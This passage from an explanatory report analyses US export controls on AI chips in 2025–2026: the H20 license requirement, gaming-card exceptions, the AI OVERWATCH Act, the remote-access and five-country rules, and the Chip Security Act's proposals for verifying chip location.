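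In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter, as the export regulations allow, that it would need a license to export the H20 to China, and that the requirement would also apply to other chips matching the H20's bandwidth. The public learned of the change from Nvidia's disclosure to investors. This was an extension in the sense used earlier, but it lacked the published text and comment period that normally make an extension easy to contest. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, had warned that if a chip was redesigned around the line to enable AI, she would control it the very next day. The H20 requirement came about sixteen months after that warning, under a new president.

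Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use, and reported that it could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20 orders in the same quarter. It expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter. In July the government said it would grant licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue. Nvidia reported no H20 sales to customers in China for the quarter that ended in late July, and by then Chinese officials were questioning the chip's security.

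These losses show how expensive it is to build a product around a threshold that an agency can change by letter. They are weaker evidence of overreach, because the H20 was a data center chip sold for AI and restricting it fits the aim of the 2022 controls. Nvidia had also been on notice.

The table compares the cards discussed so far. The scores come from Nvidia's published peak speeds, and the last column gives each card's export status for China before any individual license.

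| Card | Sold for | TPP | Density | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,280 | 8.7 | Controlled; may use the license exception |
| RTX 4090D | Gaming | about 4,700 | 7.7 | Outside the AI chip controls |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | about 6,700 | 8.9 | Controlled; may use the license exception |
| RTX 5090D | Gaming | about 4,750 | 6.3 | Under the speed line; later replaced |
| L40S | Data centers | about 5,860 | 9.6 | Strictest category, by speed |
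| L4 | Data centers | about 1,940 | 6.6 | Strictest category, by density |
| H20 | Data centers | 2,368 | 2.9 | Under every 2023 threshold; license required by letter |

### How much gaming cards matter for AI

Controlling gaming cards would be plain overreach if they were useless for AI. In *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, written before the release of the RTX 5090 and GPT-5, the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy found that Chinese organizations were probably already using American gaming cards for small and medium AI jobs. News reports described workshops that added memory to the cards or rebuilt them to fit server racks, and resellers who stockpiled them.

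Gaming cards are attractive because a high-end one costs less than a tenth as much as a data center GPU, and IAPS calculated that it delivers three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. Much of that advantage disappears in practice because gaming cards have less memory bandwidth, fit awkwardly in server racks and use drivers that Nvidia does not license for data centers. IAPS judged these problems manageable with a lot of engineering, but estimated that data center GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and five times as fast by 2035.

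IAPS simulated three scenarios to 2035 to see what a determined buyer could achieve. In the baseline, Chinese buyers import cards legally while taking care not to provoke stricter controls. IAPS considered this likely if controls on Chinese chip-making worked and policy on gaming cards stayed much the same. In the second, a buyer invests massively and keeps broad access to the market. IAPS used this as an upper bound but called it implausible, because imports on that scale would probably provoke BIS to act. In the third, better enforcement leaves the buyer with less legal access and forces them to rely partly on smuggling.

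A well-funded effort could assemble hundreds of thousands of cards, or even millions, within ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number to about a third. Such a stockpile would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much compute as IAPS expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5. But it would probably provide at most a fifth as much compute as the AI chips China makes itself.

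The last estimate supports leaving most gaming cards alone, but it is one of the least certain because it depends on a forecast of Chinese chip production over a decade. IAPS itself thought that the incentive to stockpile would largely vanish if China's own chips improved enough to perform about as well as high-end gaming cards. Since then the United States has begun reviewing H200 sales to Chinese buyers case by case, and a laboratory that can get H200s has little reason to take apart gaming cards.

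IAPS advised BIS to keep the distinction between data center chips and other chips for now. Chip designers can build around any precise technical definition, as the H800 and H20 showed, and IAPS knew of no definition good enough to replace the distinction. It recommended that BIS look for such a definition and, in the meantime, track where the cards go and require exporters to check their customers as a condition of the exception.

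Yet IAPS also recommended that BIS deny the exception to organizations on its blacklists and for any future gaming card that is highly suitable for large AI jobs. The blacklist restriction would affect few gamers, but the restriction on future cards could affect many, because a card that is better for games is usually better for AI too. The effect would depend on how BIS interpreted "highly suitable". To reduce the conflict, IAPS asked manufacturers to make gaming cards more clearly different from data center cards. The RTX 5090D, which has its full set of cores but restricted AI speed, is roughly that kind of card.

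Manufacturers have had a reason to keep gaming cards distinct from data center chips, since a customer who can use cheap gaming cards will not buy expensive data center ones. IAPS warned that export controls could reverse this incentive. If gaming cards became the only chips Nvidia could sell to China in quantity, the company would gain by making them better at AI.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Some members of Congress want to write the chip controls into law so that BIS could not relax them on its own. The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from three Republicans and three Democrats, would require a license to send "covered" chips to China and several other countries. BIS would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a license.

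The bill's definition of a covered chip includes chips at the lowest limits of the 2023 rule. A chip qualifies if it has a TPP of at least 4,800, a TPP of at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. It also qualifies on bandwidth alone if its memory reaches 1,400 gigabytes per second, its links reach 1,100, or the two together reach 1,700. The bandwidth test would cover the H20 and, on these numbers, the RTX 5090 and the first RTX 5090D.

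But the bill excludes every chip and product "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". Unlike the BIS rule, it sets no speed limit on this exclusion, so even the RTX 5090 would fall outside the new requirement. It also excludes ordinary processors, such as those in personal computers. The existing BIS controls would remain, however, so an exporter would still need an exception or a license for an RTX 5090.

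An exclusion in a statute is also harder to undo than one in a regulation. The bill would let BIS change the definition's technical parameters starting two years after the government delivers a required AI strategy. BIS would first have to consult Congress and win a majority vote in an interagency committee. The exclusion contains no technical parameter, so BIS probably could not use this power to remove it.

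The bill treats lower-end data center chips much more harshly. It orders BIS to refuse all licenses for "restricted" chips, which include those with a TPP of 21,000 or more and any data center chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 that meets one of the three lower tests for speed and density. BIS would therefore have to refuse licenses for a new inference card with the L4's modest speed and density, while it could still approve the H200, which is about eight times as fast but went on sale earlier. The sponsors may mean to freeze China's access at the technology of 2025, but a chip's release date is a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

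### Gaming cards and the five-country rule of 2026

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, for all end users except those with American headquarters or parent companies. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the agency gave a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" as its reason. Its summary of the rule repeatedly mentions data centers but does not mention gaming.

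The fastest gaming cards nevertheless appear to fall within the requirement. It covers the same classifications of chips and related products as the existing AI controls, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 are in those classifications because their TPP exceeds 4,800, but slower cards such as the RTX 5080 are not.

Whether a shipment of RTX 5090s needs a license then depends on the exceptions. National Law Review reports that most exceptions are unavailable for the five countries, but that one for chip manufacturing and "several other specified exceptions" remain available in some circumstances. It does not mention ACA, the exception that gaming cards have used in the countries controlled since 2023. If BIS kept ACA for the five countries, little will change for shops. Otherwise, a retailer in Singapore would face a stricter rule than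 one in a country BIS has controlled for three years.

The first reported disruption concerned AI hardware. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*, describes a report that Nvidia had told Dell, Supermicro and other server makers to suspend shipments to all of the five countries except Brazil. An importer of RTX 5090s without an exception would have to apply for a license, even if every card was going into a gaming computer. BIS would review applications case by case for their effect on national security.

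## Rented computing and the remote-access rule of 2026

A company that rents computing power sends its programs and data over the internet to a data center, which runs the programs and returns the results. The company never takes possession of a chip. For years BIS treated this arrangement as a service outside its export rules. In the guidance that WilmerHale quotes, BIS reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." A supplier needed a license to ship a controlled server to a Chinese company, but a data center in a third country apparently needed none to let the same company use such a server remotely.

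The distinction became important as BIS closed off most ways for Chinese companies to buy the best chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review, and operators built data centers there to serve customers in China. Some of the chips were probably smuggled into China, but Chinese companies had little reason to smuggle them when renting them was, as far as anyone knew, legal.

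### The identity checks proposed in 2024

The US government's first plan for foreign renters of computing power was to identify them, originally because of hacking rather than AI. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers to attack American targets and vanishing before investigators could trace them. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out both orders.

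The reporting duty would have affected only a few customers, but the identity checks would have applied however little computing a customer rented. A cloud company would have had to collect a foreign customer's name, address, contact details and means of payment whether the customer was training a model or hosting a hobby website, even on a free trial. Because a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without checking, it would also have had to ask Americans for enough information to establish that they were American.

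Cloud companies and their trade associations objected to the cost, to the amount of personal data they would have to hold, and to the likelihood that foreign customers would move to foreign providers. Their complaint that the rule was too broad was strong as far as AI was concerned, because the AI purpose concerned only very large customers. But officials had added that purpose to a measure designed against hackers, who need very little computing power, so a size limit would have defeated the original purpose.

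The Commerce Department had not issued a final rule when President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order, which had been the basis for the training reports. The identity checks were based on Trump's own 2021 order, which he left in place, but he did not revive the proposal then.

### Who needs a license under the 2026 rule

BIS released the rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an end-use control, so the need for a license depends on how the goods will be used. Anyone who exports a controlled chip or server, or passes one on abroad, needs a license if they know it is going to a data center that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, of which only China matters commercially.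 Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries besides Macau, while Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney count 22.

The threshold is about 758 H100s, as calculated earlier. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which implies about 36,000 TPP each. In A100s, the chip the 2022 rule targeted, it would be about 2,400. Unless BIS raises the threshold, the number of chips that fit under it will keep falling with each generation, although the amount of computing stays the same.

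BIS adds up a customer's capacity across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and workloads so that they function as one. An operator therefore cannot stay under the limit by dividing a customer's work among them. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s at each of two linked sites, its total is 800, or 12.7 million TPP, and the operator's supplier needs a license.

According to Holland & Knight, the requirement also covers data centers whose non-Chinese customers train AI models for a Chinese company, help to train them, or provide models to one. An Indian firm that rents 1,000 H100s and supplies a model to a Chinese retailer could therefore trigger the requirement, even if nobody in China logs in to the data center. This may be the broadest part of the rule. In the same document, BIS abolished the Diffusion Rule's license requirement for exporting model weights.

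### What a supplier has to know

A supplier needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, but export law defines that word broadly to include awareness of a high probability of such use, as Jones Day notes. The supplier must obtain information about how the data center checks its customers, including whether people in China or the other listed places own or control any of them, directly or indirectly. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

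BIS had already put some of this burden on buyers in China. Its January 2026 rule on sales there requires a Chinese buyer of licensed chips to screen its remote users and keep out unauthorized ones. The November rule places a similar duty on foreign data centers that never dealt with BIS.

The duty continues after delivery. If a data center in Japan at first serves only Japanese customers and later rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a license, even though no chip has moved. Whoever owns or operates the hardware is responsible, including an operator that had no part in importing it. Suppliers that ship without a license must therefore warn the recipient in writing about later changes of use.

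License exceptions do not apply unless BIS provides otherwise, according to National Law Review (2026). But BIS will review license applications case by case, whereas it generally presumes it will deny licenses for direct sales of the best chips to China. So the government restricts renting somewhat less severely than buying.

Existing operators have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

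### The exemption for recommendation systems

BIS exempted computing that customers use only for "commercial recommender systems", the programs that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. It reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption narrows the rule in practice, because ranking videos and products takes a great deal of computing power and Chinese internet companies do it on a large scale.

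To qualify for the exemption, a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting. One that also writes product descriptions does not qualify, because it generates new content. The supplier must also report the customer, the amount of computing and the checks it has performed. A data center that relies on the exemption therefore needs to know what its customer's programs do as well as who the customer is. Asking what the programs do is more intrusive than the question it avoids by using the exemption. Katten also found that the regulation appears to contradict BIS's introduction to it. The regulation excludes these systems, but the introduction states that operators already serving them may continue for 90 days and then need a license.

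### Licenses for five more countries

The requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is simpler and in one respect broader, because it depends on where the chips are going, regardless of how many there are or who will use them. Unless an exception applies, a supplier needs a license to send even a single H100 to a Brazilian hospital with no foreign customers. BIS will consider how well each country controls its own exports and how far it cooperates with American enforcement, neither of which the hospital can influence.

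Recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States need no license, provided that the exporter sends BIS a monthly report listing the parties, their parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data center in Malaysia without waiting for BIS, while its Malaysian competitor has to apply. American ownership may well reduce the risk of smuggling, because a US parent has more to lose in a US court. The exemption also gives American firms a commercial advantage, which BIS did not present as a purpose of the rule. However, WilmerHale points out that the remote-access control has no exception for data centers that American companies run.

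Holland & Knight report a further requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions among approved companies. Katten and Jones Day do not list this requirement. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, so adding a sixth will be easier than adding the first five, which took a new regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system.

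### The dispute over authority

Congress was already considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the 2018 export control statute to let BIS restrict foreign adversaries' access to controlled technology through the cloud. BIS lobbied for the bill, and the House passed it in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued its own rule ten months later.

WilmerHale infers from this history that BIS supported the bill on the premise that the agency needed a new law. In the firm's analysis, BIS now appears to regulate chip exports and also a service that foreign companies supply to foreign customers. That would be a large exception to the agency's own guidance on cloud computing, and the firm finds it unclear whether the 2018 statute authorizes every part of the rule. Jones Day describes the change similarly, as a license requirement based on services that a company provides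 through controlled goods.

BIS's main argument is that the rule logically extends the existing controls, which already required a license to ship these chips to a Chinese company's offices anywhere in the world. The agency's lobbying is also weaker evidence against its authority than it seems, because agencies often support bills that would only confirm a power they already have.

The argument is strongest for new sales. Export law has long let BIS refuse a license because of what a buyer will do with the goods, which can include renting them to a Chinese company. The treatment of changes after the sale also has a basis in the older regulations, which define an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. Moving a cluster from Japanese to Chinese customers arguably fits that definition. An opponent would answer that the end user of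 a chip is the company that operates it, as BIS seemed to assume in its cloud guidance.

BIS has a weaker legal case for requiring licenses from services that were already running. WilmerHale observes that the rule does not identify the prohibition those operators would breach by continuing without a license. The stated penalty, future export restrictions, suggests that BIS is relying on operators' need for more chips. That threat may work very well, since a data center that cannot buy the next generation of chips will soon lose customers, but BIS may still lack the legal power to require the license.

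BIS's claim that the 2023 controls always covered renting is weaker still. The agency applies it where a company from China or another listed country remotely used more than 50% of a data center's computing capacity, and it advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call the agency's assertions about past deployments "contestable", and BIS's own conduct supports that view. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains that in May 2025 the agency described supplying a cloud company that trains models for Chinese firms as a red flag, a sign of possible prohibited weapons or military-intelligence use. That warning was oddly mild if most such rentals were already unlawful. The Diffusion Rule had also made the 2023 requirement confusing to locate by moving part of it to another section of the regulations,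 as Holland & Knight (2026) had noted in June.

Some companies had learned of the 50% test, or something like it, shortly before the rule came out. Nvidia told data center operators in early November that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. An operator that followed this advice could easily break the new rule, because a 49% Chinese share of a data center with 10,000 H100s is 4,900 chips, more than six times the limit.

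The way the rule was released added to the doubts. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department relied on the 2018 statute to issue the 132-page rule without prior notice and comment. The department had known about the rental gap since at least October 2023, when it asked cloud companies about it. The rule appeared days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, amid scrutiny of the company's dealings with a customer, Megaspeed. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, attributed the timing to that controversy. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, an unusual credit that WilmerHale takes as evidence of disagreement within the government.

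A court may never resolve the question of authority. The 2018 statute exempts export controls from most of the general law under which companies challenge federal regulations, so a challenger would probably have to show that BIS acted plainly outside its powers or violated the Constitution. A company that depends on BIS for licenses also has good reason not to sue it. The Remote Access Security Act, if passed, would largely settle the question for future rentals, but not for those already made since 2023. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

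### Small customers and large checks

Someone who rents one H100 uses 0.13% of the threshold, and a start-up that rents a server with eight uses about 1%. Neither needs a license, and a customer with no connection to the listed countries faces no limit. By this measure the rule is much narrower than the identity checks of 2024.

But the threshold is low by the standards of frontier training. At the 30% utilization assumed earlier, 758 H100s would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, a fifth of the EU's threshold and 2% of the 10^26 in Biden's order. They could train GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, in a little over two weeks. BIS aimed the rule at running advanced models as well as training them. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, which makes a low limit easier to defend, but the low limit also means the rule covers a good deal of ordinary commercial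 work.

WilmerHale complains that the Diffusion Rule allowed more than twice as much computing power without a license. The old limit was 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), or about 1,700 H100s, so the new limit is 45% of the old one. But this comparison makes the new rule look stricter than it is, because the two limits measure different things. The old limit applied to all the hardware a recipient imported without a license, whoever its customers were, while the new one counts only the computing power that a data center provides to companies from the listed countries. A Polish university that wants 3,000 H100s for its own research therefore has more freedom under the 2026 rule than it would have had under the Diffusion Rule's general license requirement.

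Small customers could still be affected if BIS adds together the computing power they rent. WilmerHale describes the threshold as counting the access that covered companies receive at a data center, which suggests a single total, while Katten advises operators to track computing power for each customer group. Under a single total, 95 unrelated Chinese start-ups renting one eight-chip server each would push a data center over the limit, although none of them could train a model of military interest. The operator would then have to turn away the ninety-fifth start-up or apply for a license on behalf of all of them.

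The ownership checks have no such threshold. A data center cannot tell how much it provides to Chinese-owned companies until it knows which customers those are, so it also has to question customers who turn out to have no link with China. BIS set no minimum stake in the wording that Holland & Knight quotes, whereas its Affiliates Rule uses 50%. A Singapore software company with one Chinese investor may need to explain who its shareholders are to rent a few chips, even if the answer never leads to a license application. The burden is modest compared with what banks ask of their customers, but it falls on many people the rule was not meant to restrict.

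Operators are likely to go further than BIS requires. Katten recommends contracts that ban use by companies from the listed countries and let operators audit and suspend customers. It also urges lenders to investigate a data center's customers before financing it. Such a ban would be cheaper for the operator than counting TPP, but it would exclude even the start-up with eight chips, whose rental is lawful.

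The rule controls chips that leave the United States, so it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents American chips in Virginia. Under the 2024 proposal, the government would at least have learned who that customer was. Defenders of the rule can reply that data centers in the United States are easier to watch and are subject to American courts. Still, the same Chinese customer may now find it easier to rent from a data center in Virginia than from one in Johor.

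The Bureau of Industry and Security can extend the control without writing another general rule by notifying individual companies that they need a license for particular goods or destinations, much as it did with Nvidia over the H20. Its stated aims are also broader than those of 2022. Besides weapons and cyber-espionage, it named "algorithmic theft, and weaponized disinformation" among the threats, and a government could apply the last of these to many kinds of AI service.

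China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and of breaking understandings between the two countries, according to VOA. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule, saying it closes loopholes that China had exploited for years. Morrison Foerster urged companies to use their public comments to challenge the size of the threshold and the way BIS adds up capacity. BIS will accept comments until January 19, 2027, four weeks before operators' licenses for existing services are due.

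## Tracking the location of exported chips

BIS can license a chip sale but has little means of finding out where the chips go afterwards. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, smugglers usually work through a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia, which imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill of that name by CAIS Action Fund, the campaign arm of the Center for AI Safety, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024.

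The remote-access rule already holds owners responsible for what happens to chips after delivery, but it relies only on paperwork. The Chip Security Act would add checks on the chips themselves.

### How a location check works

Satellite positioning is a poor tool for this job, because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data center and are easy to fake. The method that supporters favor relies on timing. Recent Nvidia data center GPUs hold a cryptographic key with which a chip can prove its identity. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs it with its key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

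distance ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) / 2

Light covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's signed reply within 2 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip is at most 300 kilometers away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

Slow networks can only make a chip look farther away than it is. A congested line may therefore cause a false alarm, but rerouting traffic cannot make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore. To fake that, a smuggler would have to extract the key from the chip and use it on another machine near the landmark.

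The CAIS Action Fund says the method can place a chip to within about 50 miles. That precision requires a landmark server near the chip, since light makes a 100-mile round trip in about half a millisecond. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that the method would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The firmware update might cost less than $1 million. A demonstration on H100s used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks, so fewer new servers could be needed.

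A location check does not show who is using the chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a policy group that opposes the bill, points out that a chip in Singapore could be part of a cloud run by Google or belong to a Chinese shell company. Location checks could therefore expose smuggling but not illegal renting. They also do not work on a chip that is switched off.

### Two versions of the bill

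Senator Tom Cotton introduced the first version, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), in May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced an almost identical House bill the same month. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In June 2026, Huizenga offered a much longer text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an addition to a larger bill.

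| Clause | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Every chip and computer in the listed export categories | Similar categories, minus anything not designed or marketed for data centers, ordinary processors and network switches |
| Duty | Location verification before export | Any mechanism that reliably shows whether a product has gone to a forbidden destination |
| Deadline | 180 days | Report in 210 days, final rule in a year |
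| Later additions | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Kill switches, geofencing, hardware changes | Not mentioned | The law does not direct Commerce to require them |
| Record of each chip's location and user | Allowed; license holders supply the data | Allowed; nearly everyone who handles the chips may have to supply data |
| Waiver | None | Possible on strict conditions, with notice to Congress |

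The bill's first version covered the RTX 4090 because the card is in the listed export categories and the bill made no exception for gaming. It also applied to exports to every foreign country, so a card shipped to a shop in Germany would have needed location verification. TechRadar's headline, *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, was a fair description.

Like the AI OVERWATCH Act, the amendment excludes gaming cards regardless of speed. It also orders Commerce to keep revising the definition so that it covers only data center products. Scope clauses more often let an agency widen a rule than require it to keep the rule narrow. The amendment gives Commerce more discretion over data center products, since it extends to items "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to the listed ones. Small inference cards such as the L4 remain covered.

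The amendment made the duty itself more flexible. Trade associations had objected that many data centers have no connection to outside networks, so no landmark server could reach their chips. The amendment lets Commerce accept on-site audits, or regular attestations from an American company that all its chips are accounted for. A foreign operator can use attestations only if Commerce judges it reliable, so American firms would have the easier path, as they do under the licensing rule for Malaysia and four other countries.

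### The kill-switch clause

A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing would stop it from working outside a permitted area. The fear that the bill would lead to one or the other had some basis. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist who became a sponsor of the House bill, told Reuters in 2025 that he also wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from booting up. The 2025 text did not go that far, but it ordered Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips and ways to verify what work a chip is doing. Commerce would then have had to require whatever it found appropriate, without another vote in Congress. Because the bill allowed mechanisms to be added for any national security or foreign policy objective that the Secretary of Commerce considered appropriate, a Secretary could have used them for purposes other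 than preventing smuggling.

The amendment drops both studies and the open-ended objective. It also adds that nothing in it "may be construed to direct the Secretary" to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, or any mechanism that may hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing. This clause does not forbid the Secretary from requiring kill switches, so the CAIS Action Fund overstates the text when it says the bill "explicitly forbids" them.

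The difference could matter later, because the amendment lets Commerce require "enhanced" mechanisms after a further assessment and leaves the Secretary's other enforcement powers under the 2018 export control statute untouched. A Secretary who wanted a kill switch could argue that this discretion was wide enough to require one, and manufacturers would reply that Congress plainly meant to keep such devices out. Adding the words "the Secretary may not require" such devices to the amendment would settle the matter.

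The amendment's exemption for chips inside the United States has the same weak wording, but this is less of a problem because the main duty applies only to chips that leave the country or change hands abroad.

### A record of chips and their users

Both versions let Commerce keep a record of the location and current end user of every covered chip abroad. The 2025 bill required only companies with an export license or other authorization to supply the data. The amendment covers fewer products but extends the duty to anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight or distribution, so a company that guards a warehouse could have to answer questions.

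The dispute over rented computing is also about the term "end user," which neither version defines. The record will be a list of data centers if Commerce counts only the companies that operate the chips, but it could include cloud customers if Commerce also counts companies that rent them. Even then, the record would not include gaming cards or chips in American homes, which some proposals for registering privately owned GPUs would cover.

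The CAIS Action Fund says government surveillance is not a concern because the data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That may be how companies would run the checks, but the bill's record clause lets Commerce collect the location and user of each chip even without such evidence.

### Backdoors

In 2025, Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, apparently because of the bill. Nvidia then publicly stated, as quoted by the CAIS Action Fund: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. The company had a commercial reason to speak in absolute terms, because any foreign customer, not only a Chinese one, might hesitate to buy a chip that reports to the US government.

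Location checks by themselves do not require a backdoor or a kill switch. The CAIS Action Fund adds that the chip's owner could see and control the software, which could not read the owner's data or detect which model a chip is training. It quotes Nvidia's view that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors."

But an owner who controls the software can also turn it off, so the check works only if the authorities treat a missing confirmation as a warning. The amendment lets Commerce require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after reasonable time for repairs. An honest operator with a faulty network would have to explain the failure, which is a real burden but a smaller one than a chip that stops working.

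The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that attackers could exploit the mechanism itself. The same chips go into American government, military and hospital systems, so a flaw could reveal where those chips are or help an attacker shut them down. The Center compares the bill to the Clipper chip, but supporters reply that Clipper gave the government access to the content of messages and location checks would not.

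Much of the Center's case concerns the 2025 text. The Center says that manufacturers would "in effect" install a kill switch, which was an overstatement even then, because the bill ordered a study first. The amendment has removed the study. The Center also expected extra components and lower performance, but both are unlikely if the check is a software update that sends an occasional signed reply. The objection that new software creates new weak points still holds, though it applies less to chips in the United States, where nobody would have to install the software. Even so, a manufacturer might ship one version worldwide to save money.

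### Whether buyers would go elsewhere

Industry groups argued that tracking would make American chips less competitive. If foreign governments distrust tracked chips, they may turn to Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker. However, Transformer judged in 2025 that Chinese chips were still far behind in quality and scale.

The CAIS Action Fund answers that the United States is already worse off for not knowing where its chips are, because it has to choose between restricting exports to whole regions and tolerating smuggling. Its case has looked stronger since November 2026, when BIS imposed license requirements on five countries because of the risk of diversion. A Brazilian hospital that could prove where its chips were would be a good candidate for an exemption. Both versions of the bill call for Commerce to recommend more flexible export rules for chips with security mechanisms, but neither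 requires it to relax any rules, so buyers could face both tracking and license requirements.

### Nvidia's own tracking tool

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Foster, Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment on his account.

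Nvidia had introduced software that could locate its chips three months before the association's letter, in December 2025. The tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, is an open-source program that customers install on their servers. It sends data on the chips' health, power use, workload levels and location to an Nvidia cloud service, and it cannot disable a chip. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that an opt-in tool would do little against smuggling, since operators could decline to use it. The association's doubts therefore had more force than the tool's existence suggests, because chips are much harder to locate when customers want to hide them.

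Nvidia then made the tool compulsory for a growing group of customers. In November 2026 it began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enroll if they wanted to be official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On November 30 it said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they could show the chips' identity and location in Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, fewer than smugglers may have taken to China in 2024 alone.

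The plan has gaps. Nvidia has announced no timetable, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalties for customers who refuse. The tool can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, it collects data without that proof.

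In under a year, a voluntary management tool became a condition of doing business for foreign cloud firms, though no law required it. The tool also collects more data than a location check needs, including how heavily the chips are being used. A law with a defined purpose and a comment period could be less intrusive than the private requirement it replaces, but the bill would not limit what Nvidia asks of its customers.

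### The December hearing

Jensen Huang, back as chief executive 11 days after his resignation, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. Although he had said in 2025 that there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, he told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to the Los Angeles Times' *I need to be more careful* (2026). He blamed a long supply chain and said that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted chips.

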